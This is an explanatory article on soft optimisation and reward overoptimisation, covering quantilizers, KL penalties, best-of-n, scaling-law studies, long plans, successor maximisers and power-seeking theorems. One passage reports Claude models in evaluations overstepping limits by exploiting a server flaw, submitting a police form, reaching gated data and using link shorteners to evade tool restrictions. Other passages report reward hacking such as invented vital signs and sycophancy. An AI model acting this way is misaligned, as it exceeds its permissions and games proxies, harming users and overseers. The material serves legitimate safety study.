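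P\*(y) = γ(y) × exp(U(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check it, solve for U(y), which gives β log(P\*(y) ÷ γ(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective leaves β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of P from P\*. The first term does not depend on P, and the second is smallest when P equals P\*.

The other method, best-of-n sampling, needs no further training. The model writes n drafts, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring draft.

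Best-of-n has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The system can return a response only if it is among the n drafts, and the chance of that is at most n × γ(y), so no response becomes more than n times as likely and the expected hidden harm rises at most n-fold. Unlike the quantilizer, best-of-n doesn't guarantee the highest average score within that limit, because all n drafts may be mediocre. With ten drafts, the best one falls outside the top 10% of responses about 35% of the time.

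The table shows three rules applied to the 1,000 plans with one exploit worth −20. Each rule makes the exploit about ten times as likely as it is under γ.

| Rule | KL divergence from γ, in bits | Average proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantilizer | 3.3 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Best of 10 | 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

For a quantilizer, the KL divergence equals the number of bits at the cut-off, log₂(1/q). For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is less than for a quantilizer with q = 1/n because the selection is less sharp.

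The KL-penalised system stays within the tenfold limit only because the exploit's score is barely above 1. If the exploit scored 2, that system would choose it 99.5% of the time. The other two rules would choose it no more often than before, since they use only the ranking. A direct limit on KL divergence also allows large increases in an action's probability. If γ takes an action one time in a million, a system limited to 1.3 nats (1.9 bits) could take it 12% of the time. Best-of-10 would take it at most one time in 100,000.

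A KL limit does give some protection if the proxy's errors are bounded. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that if the errors lie within a range of width M, the average overestimate can rise by at most M × √(KL ÷ 2), with KL in nats. For the 1,000 plans, this allows a rise of 17, although the actual rise is 0.19. Taylor's limit for a 10% quantilizer is far tighter, at 0.21.

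Matrenok and colleagues replaced each score with its quantile, the share of γ's responses that score no higher. They did this to make training easier, because Z then equals β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. The change also restores a limit like the quantilizer's, since no response can become more than about 1/β times as likely. With β = 0.1, an exploit that scored 2 would again be chosen about one time in 100. Limiting the influence of extreme scores need not make a model less useful, since on programming problems the method raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for a standard method that learns from preferences.

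### Where true reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its judgements, then optimised a version of GPT-3 against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the score from the 6-billion-parameter model, which served as the true reward, rose at first and then fell.

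If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. According to the formulas, the gain from best-of-n falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

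Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered less, and versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence. These results fit Gillen's proposal to set the amount of optimisation according to how reliable the proxy is.

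Gao and colleagues also show that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from γ than best-of-n did for the same gain, partly because training can change a model in ways unrelated to the score. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given divergence. The penalty affected true reward like stopping training early, although they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

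The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The decline remained after correcting for response length.

True reward does not always rise to a peak and then fall. If a proxy overrates every response by the same amount, for example, best-of-n never does worse as n grows. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues that also identifies cases where true reward falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

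Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The K in the formula comes from the fact that a distribution within K nats of γ can raise the average of such rewards by at most σ√(2K). The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest, so at best the system can find the best relevant response among those 2M.

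Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), optimising harder cannot raise this limit. Each doubling of the data therefore supports at most about one more bit of optimisation. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds nine bits but raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. Their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and they used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. With error-free comparisons, the highest true reward rose with the square root of log M, and this relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. However, they needed the true reward to find each peak.

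### Errors that softness does not contain

If the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, a KL penalty can fail completely. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. A model could choose responses with errors above 1,000 one time in 100 and otherwise behave like γ. This would raise its average score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence from γ of only 0.15 nats. If it instead chose responses with errors above a million one time in 100,000, its average score would also rise by at least about 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Its average true value would barely change. If the errors followed a standard bell curve, raising the average error by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

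Kwa and colleagues proved the general result that, with heavy-tailed error, some model can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, while its true value is no better than the base model's. They don't claim that training will find such a model, and think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing. The problem can't occur if the score is bounded, as a quantile is.

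Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 ordinary responses looked close to a bell curve, although its scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text with an unusually high score, and the best example scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The base model was so unlikely to write this text that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. These reward models therefore showed little sign of the heavy tails that the theorem requires. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not independent of true value.

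Errors on common responses are harder to deal with, because selecting less strongly may not avoid them. Wahi shows this with an exact calculation for five possible outputs and two proxies.

| Output | Probability under γ | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
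| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A random draw from γ has an average true reward of 0.31. Wahi compares this with a bounded method, which stands in for editing a prompt and can shift the probabilities only in one fixed way and by a limited amount. With proxy A, the bounded method averages 0.60, while best-of-n peaks at 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as it concentrates on output e. With proxy B, the bounded method averages only 0.04, because it favours the worthless output that was already the most common.

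A 20% quantilizer has the same strength and weakness, earning 0.79 with proxy A and nothing with proxy B. But developers could tell the two proxies apart by checking ordinary outputs, since half of them would reveal B's large error. The average overestimate under γ is 0.023 for A and 0.45 for B. By Taylor's formula, A is therefore guaranteed 0.71 at q = 20%, while the best guarantee for B is 0.30, which requires almost no selection. Soft optimisation puts proxy A in the value target but cannot put B there.

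Limiting the size of a prompt edit does not reliably limit optimisation either, since one line can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt used vocabulary favoured by the model that judged the system's explanations. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

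### Avoiding errors and repairing them

A system can also use information about where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar responses from the reward model's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its predictions are worse for unusual responses, so the size of its error measures unfamiliarity. The penalty resembles Gillen's rule of ranking plans by their worst-case value, which also marks down plans whose value is uncertain.

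They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B with up to 512 drafts per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the best number of drafts, then with 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
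| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Yu and colleagues say that accuracy on GSM8K rises steadily with more drafts, but their figures show a small decline after the peak. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. The reward model's errors on those tests must have been too common for the penalty to correct, as with Wahi's proxy B.

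The measure of unfamiliarity also has to use the right features. When the small network learned to reproduce random features instead of the reward model's own, accuracy with 512 drafts never exceeded 75%. A larger network reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but did slightly worse, because it also predicted them well for unusual responses. Some of the improvement may come from rewarding the expected format. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and badly formatted, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

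An alternative is to correct the proxy before optimising it. Checking a random sample of ordinary responses finds rare errors inefficiently. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, instead sample from the model that would result from optimising the uncorrected proxy, with extra weight on its rarer responses. Experts label this "envelope" sample, and developers use the labels to correct the proxy. Sampling from an optimised distribution helps with the 1,000 plans even without the extra weight. A hundred random plans usually don't include the exploit, but a hundred draws from a 10% quantilizer include it 63% of the time.

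Their theory limits the loss from optimising the corrected proxy to

coverage × (variance of the remaining error) ÷ 2β

The variance is over the responses that experts labelled. Coverage is the largest factor by which any model that training could produce makes a response more likely than it was in that sample. If the labels come from γ, coverage has much the same role as 1/q in Taylor's limit. Choosing a better sample lowers coverage without making the optimisation softer.

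In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a larger model scored them for completeness. That score encouraged invented vital signs, such as blood pressure readings that nobody had taken. Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the scoring instructions using just eight labelled notes, then trained Qwen3-4B. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. Another language model supplied the labels and the final quality ratings, so the experiment does not show whether physicians would agree.

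In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. It originally agreed with the user 3.1% of the time, but optimising a proxy that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after training on 256 labels from ordinary responses, but only 2.1% with 256 labels from the envelope. The experiment was an exact calculation with only two possible answers per question, so it isolates the effect of choosing better labels but leaves out the difficulties of real training.

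### Do current models behave softly?

In January 2025, in the comments on *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen wrote that language models "don't really cause Edge Instantiation problems". Edge instantiation means satisfying a badly stated goal in a strange or extreme way. He suggested that the models have many internal tendencies towards normal behaviour and "kinda quantilize by default", but doubted that a more creative system would do the same.

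Another user replied with two examples from Minecraft. When someone asked Claude Sonnet to collect wood, it took the wood from a person's house. When a player asked for protection, Claude kept teleporting to them and building walls around them whenever monsters were near, so they could not move. Gillen conceded that these were good points and said he would count such agents as creative to some extent. He thought Claude might have taken wood from the house because it failed to observe its surroundings properly. The other user answered that it could be both kinds of failure, since an instruction not to break the house would probably have prevented it.

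More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real computer systems. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the sensitive form was a message to a police department in which Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed it might have information about a homicide.

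Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it disclosed in July and September. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's diagnosis included a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

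These incidents are a reason not to rely on current models to stop when a task meets an obstacle, but they are weaker evidence about how strongly the models select. People also use link shorteners to get around filters, so a system that only imitated people would sometimes do the same. The problem would then be harmful behaviour in the base distribution, as with Wahi's proxy B, and a softer search would not remove it. Training that rewards finished tasks could also have made workarounds much more common than they are among people. The small models that overshot their targets in *BioBlue* seemed to fail in a third way, by repeating their own earlier answers.

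Developers could distinguish between the first two explanations by testing a model on the same tasks before and after training it to complete them. If workarounds rose from 1% of attempts to 40%, training would have applied at least 5.3 bits of selection for them, which is the most a 2.5% quantilizer could apply. If the rate hardly changed, the workarounds would probably come from the original model. A quantilizer that drew its plans from the trained model would use workarounds at the higher rate even at q = 100%.

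## Long plans, successor systems and the loss of capability

Taylor's limit on harm covers a single draw from the base distribution, but an agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task. If it quantilizes each action separately, the limits multiply together, which makes the guarantee for the whole task much weaker.

### Many small selections

Suppose the lamp factory has an order for ten lamps that will hang from one beam. The manager chooses a light or a heavy model for each lamp, and the two are equally common under γ. The beam breaks only if all ten lamps are heavy. An ordinary manager would send ten heavy lamps one time in 1,024. A manager who ranks the heavier model higher and keeps the top half each time always picks the heavy one, so the beam always breaks. Keeping the top half doubles the probability of a heavy lamp at each choice, which makes the accident 1,024 times as likely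 over ten choices.

Ten choices at q = 50% use ten bits of optimisation, about as many as a maximiser uses to pick the best of 1,000 plans. To limit the total increase in harm to a factor of 10, the manager would have to keep the best 79% of options at each of ten choices, or the best 98% at each of a hundred.

Taylor illustrates the problem with two games. In each, the player names a number from 0 to 1 and scores that number, and γ makes all numbers equally likely. A player who quantilizes each game at q = 12.5% always names two numbers above 0.875. A player who instead quantilizes over pairs draws from the best 12.5% of pairs, those that total at least 1.5. Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, which happens one time in 64 under γ. The first player always causes it, while the second does so one time in eight.

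| Rule | Average total score | Increase in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Each number from the best 12.5% | 1.88 | 64 times |
| Pair from the best 12.5% of pairs | 1.67 | 8 times |
| Each number from the best 35% | 1.65 | 8 times |

The third row shows a player who quantilizes each game separately but keeps enough numbers to stay within the second player's limit. This player scores almost the same as the second, so the first player's higher score comes from selecting harder and has little to do with treating the games separately.

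The harm may lie entirely in how actions combine. In another of Taylor's examples, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and both are equally likely under γ. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million trades, it runs the file as a program, which starts a dangerous AI if the trades encode one. Someone who inspected the trades one at a time would find nothing unusual. Taylor does not expect quantilizing each trade to produce such a file. But a rule that only limits each trade to twice its ordinary probability would permit it, although γ would produce it one time in 2^1,000,000.

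### Keeping the limit over a long plan

The simplest remedy is to assume that the total harm is the sum of the harm each action does alone. Each action's expected harm is then at most 1/q times the ordinary amount, so the total is too, however many actions there are. The assumption is reasonable for the risk that single lamps fall, but it leaves out the risk involving the beam. Taylor warns that the assumption may be dangerous, and asks whether a weaker one could permit ordinary step-by-step quantilization while ruling out the share trader's file.

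In 2018 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy worked out a more general method, quantilal control. It applies to a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the action taken. Kosoy assumes that hidden harm belongs to states, and chooses the policy that maximises

(average reward) − η × (largest factor by which the policy makes any state more common)

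The reference policy plays the role of γ, and η is the average amount by which the reward overrates states under that policy. The second term is the worst case, in which all the error is in the state whose share of the agent's time has risen most compared with the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy spends 1% of its time in a state, the reward could overrate that state by 100η. If that state offers a reward of 1 and all others offer 0, the agent should seek it out only if η is below 0.01.

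Kosoy proved that the best policy under this rule can depend only on the current state if the weight on future rewards shrinks at a constant rate. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. A computer can find this policy in time polynomial in the size of the model, so quantilizing over long sequences is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

The protection depends on what a state includes in the model. If it includes the number of heavy lamps already hanging, ten heavy lamps is a separate state, and the method accounts for how much more often the manager reaches it. If it includes only the latest lamp, the model cannot represent the broken beam. For the share trader, the state would have to include the whole file. There are 2^1,000,000 possible files, so even an efficient algorithm could not handle the model.

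Gillen first chooses a distribution over whole plans, then draws a plan from it one step at a time, with each step's probability conditional on the steps already drawn. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole plan, so drawing it in steps adds no selection. The planner can fill in the steps in any order, such as backwards from the goal. If the manager quantilizes over whole orders at q = 50%, the first lamp is heavy 62% of the time. If the first nine are heavy, the tenth is heavy only half the time, because both ways of finishing the order are in the heaviest half of orders. The average order has 6.2 heavy lamps, compared with 5 under γ, and the beam breaks one time in 512.

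A commenter on Gillen's post doubted that this avoids the problem, because exact factorisations of this kind are rare. Any distribution over plans can in principle be split into steps, but finding the exact probability of a step requires considering every way the plan could continue. A real planner would have to estimate these probabilities, and its errors would multiply. If it overestimates the probability of each step in a harmful 100-step plan by 10%, the plan becomes almost 14,000 times as likely as it should be.

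### Systems that build other systems

A system that optimises softly might hand its task to one that does not. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could become a maximiser as an easy way to reach its threshold. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so the change cannot lower expected utility unless others penalise maximisers. If working out a good strategy is hard and rewriting itself is easy, the satisficer may well choose to rewrite itself.

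A commenter supplied an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer who wants at least 9 paperclips on average, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses them, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her average would be 8.5, below her target. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss, so that she will hold out for the 10 and average 9.

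Another reader pointed out that Sally could decide at the start to refuse the first prize. Armstrong took this as further support, since a satisficer that plans its whole strategy in advance would already behave like a maximiser. But this happens only when the maximiser's strategy is the only one that reaches the threshold. If Sally's threshold were 8.5, she could stay as she is, and her choice would depend on how she breaks ties. The title is therefore stronger than the argument supports, because satisficing always permits the change but requires it only in some situations.

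*Mild optimization* describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer approves of its own way of choosing, but it may approve of other ways just as much. Forbidding it to build a maximiser is harder than it sounds, because optimisation can enter a plan in many small ways. Even a thermostat pushes a room towards one temperature, and at many points in planning, taking the top-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one.

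A quantilizer is less likely to make the switch, because it cannot be more than 1/q times as likely as people are to choose any given plan. If people would almost never build an unrestricted maximiser, a mild quantilizer will rarely build one either, however high the plan scores.

This does not prove that quantilizers are stable, because plans that delegate work to an optimiser may be fairly common. Companies already use optimisation software for routes and prices. If one ordinary plan in 200 includes such a step, and these plans have the highest scores, a 10% quantilizer picks one of them 5% of the time and a 1% quantilizer does so half the time. The limit on harm also depends on what happens when people carry out these plans. A plan that was harmless with the software in the historical record could be dangerous with a much more capable optimiser.

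Gillen acknowledges that a quantilizer might create a maximiser. His best guess at a remedy is to penalise policies that gain much more power than expected of a quantilizer. He would measure power using Turner's work on attainable utility, which is about how an action changes an agent's ability to achieve other goals. A commenter replied that quantilizing agents can be reflectively stable, citing then-unpublished work by Alex Appel.

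*Mild optimization* suggests that a system's total optimisation should include the optimisation done by anything it builds. Building another equally mild AI could then count as mild. If a system used 3 bits to choose a plan and the plan created a second system that used 20, the total would be 23. To apply this rule, the first system would have to predict how hard the second will search, and the entry offers no way to do that. It calls reflective stability the key subproblem in mild optimisation.

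### Which rules seek power

A soft optimiser might also seek power itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) examines which decision rules lead to power-seeking, where power means being able to reach many different outcomes. In its simplest example, the video-game character Pac-Man can die at once or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A maximiser survives in four of them. A satisficer that accepts any utility above 3 always survives in two and survives half the time in the other four. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best two of three equally likely outcomes does the same. Averaged over all six, each rule survives two thirds of the time, as often as a random choice among the three outcomes.

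Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, such as those that require power and those that do not. If the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller, then for any utility function, at least *n* times as many rearrangements of its values favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They prove this for maximising, minimising, satisficing, taking the best of several random draws, and quantilizing with a uniform base distribution. They also prove it for choosing outcomes with probability proportional to the exponential of their utility, which is what a KL penalty produces if γ is uniform.

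The last condition matters a great deal because if 99% of the possible outcomes require power, a uniform choice among outcomes requires power 99% of the time, before any selection takes place. Choosing outcomes at random is very different from choosing actions at random. Pac-Man would soon die if he moved at random, but he usually has to stay alive to reach a randomly chosen end state. If γ is instead a distribution over human plans in which one plan in 10,000 takes power, a 10% quantilizer takes power at most one time in 1,000. Turner conjectures that the theorem extends to base distributions that give enough probability to the larger set, but a distribution over human plans need not do that.

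Counting rearrangements also does not show how likely each one is, because people do not assign utilities at random. Counting every possible ranking of the 1,000 plans had the same problem. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad critiques the bearing of such theorems on existential risk. In a LessWrong post about the paper, also called *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner calls conventional worries about utility maximisation "subtly misguided" and explains that he hesitated to share the result because it might reinforce them.

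A reader of that post asked how agents with an attainable-utility penalty escape the theorems, a question directly relevant to Gillen's remedy. The likely answer is that the theorems swap utilities between outcomes, but the penalty stays attached to the outcomes that bring power, so an agent with the penalty does not treat all outcomes alike. However, like any measure of impact, the penalty is a proxy that a hard search can exploit.

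### Solutions that nobody would have tried

The limit that makes a quantilizer unlikely to build a maximiser also makes it unlikely to do anything else that people rarely do. Suppose one ordinary research plan in a billion would lead to a cure for some disease. A 10% quantilizer picks such a plan at most one time in 100 million. To pick such a plan half the time, it needs a q of about two in a billion, which allows a 500-million-fold increase in expected harm. *Mild optimization* raises the same problem for the long run, since a quantilizer will tend to fail to achieve good outcomes that are very improbable given the current state of the world.

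Repetition could restore the lost capability. Thirty choices, each made from the best half of the options, add up to 30 bits of selection, enough to single out one plan in a billion. But the same multiplication broke the beam, so the system gains capability by giving up the guarantee.

A proposal discussed on the Alignment Forum tries to control this by having a person judge the result of each short stretch. In chess, the AI would look for a few moves that lead to a position the user rates highly but could reach alone only by luck, and then repeat the process. Over a whole game it would play much better than the user, though not as well as an unrestricted program. A critic objected that computers are so far ahead at chess that people would misjudge many of the moves both sides rate highly. The critic also worried that the AI might steer towards a distant goal through steps that each look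 harmless. The proposer answered that the AI would have no such goal, because in each stretch it optimises only the user's rating at the end. The critic accepted this, but noted that everything then depends on those ratings.

In January 2025, a commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* argued that any safeguard that reliably blocks exploits will also block creative solutions, because the two have the same structure. According to the commenter, people call an unexpected plan clever when they like the result and an exploit when they don't. On this view, the safeguard imposes an "alignment tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Gillen replied that the two differ because an exploit takes advantage of a gap between the stated goal and the actual one. He said people can detect an exploit if they have some information about the actual goal, such as the held-back requirements he proposed.

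The commenter is right about quantilizers. Suppose two plans each have a probability of one in a million under γ and a proxy score of 10, but one is a cure with a true value of 10 and the other is an exploit with a true value of −20. Every quantilizer chooses them equally often, because it uses only the scores and γ. Gillen's distinction helps only when there is other evidence about true value.

Mathematics provides such evidence, because people or programs can check a proof step by step, however unusual the idea behind it. AI systems now solve problems that had been open for decades. A problem stays open that long because everyone's attempts fail, so a mild quantilizer based on those attempts would almost certainly fail too.

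Soft optimisation has little to offer in such a search. If a system's score depends only on whether a reliable checker accepts its proof, the proxy's average error is close to zero, and under Taylor's formula the system can optimise almost without limit. The checker does not cover what the system does to get computing power or other resources during the search, so developers could let it search hard among proofs while limiting its other actions. Medicine and public policy have no comparable checker. After the successes in mathematics, people have reason to think that an unrestricted system could find solutions in those fields that they would never have tried, so staying close to ordinary plans there now seems to give up more.

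### A little more optimisation each time

A commenter on Gillen's post pointed out that people will always be tempted to let a system optimise slightly more than it does now. Each increase does little additional damage, so they may not notice they have gone too far until it is too late.

In the example of the 1,000 plans, suppose a team starts at q = 20%, looks at ten results, halves q, and repeats this twice.

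| Fraction kept, q | Average true value when the exploit is not drawn | Expected true value | Chance of drawing the exploit in ten results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.74 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.56 | 18% |

The exploit has a 70% chance of never appearing in the thirty results. In that case, the team would usually see an improvement after each change, even though each change had lowered the expected true value.

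Gillen agreed that the limit on capability will be tempting to bypass. He hopes that people will interfere less with a q that comes from a calculation than with one that someone picked by hand. The calculation does give people grounds to refuse a change. If scores are evenly spread, halving q requires the proxy's average error to fall to a quarter, so anyone who wants to halve q can be asked to show that the error has fallen that far. Thirty good results are far too few to show this. However, a team under pressure could also use an optimistic estimate of the error to get the q it wanted from the formula.

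The pressure depends on how much better the best plans score. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a 20% quantilizer averages 0.9, so a competitor that maximises can score at most about 11% more. When scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, a 20% quantilizer averages 2.6 and a competitor that keeps only the best 0.1% averages 7.9. Customers and investors who see only the scores would prefer the competitor, even if its true results were worse.

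Gillen's plan requires people to resist this pressure only temporarily. He wants to use a softly optimising AI as an assistant for fairly simple, limited tasks in alignment research, then use what it helps discover to build more powerful systems safely. The assistant would have to be useful enough without the unprecedented ideas that soft optimisation tends to exclude. It would also complete many tasks. If their harms just add up, a 10% quantilizer does at most ten times the harm of people doing the same work. If the harm comes from how the results fit together, as with the lamps on the beam, people have to check the combined result as well as each task.
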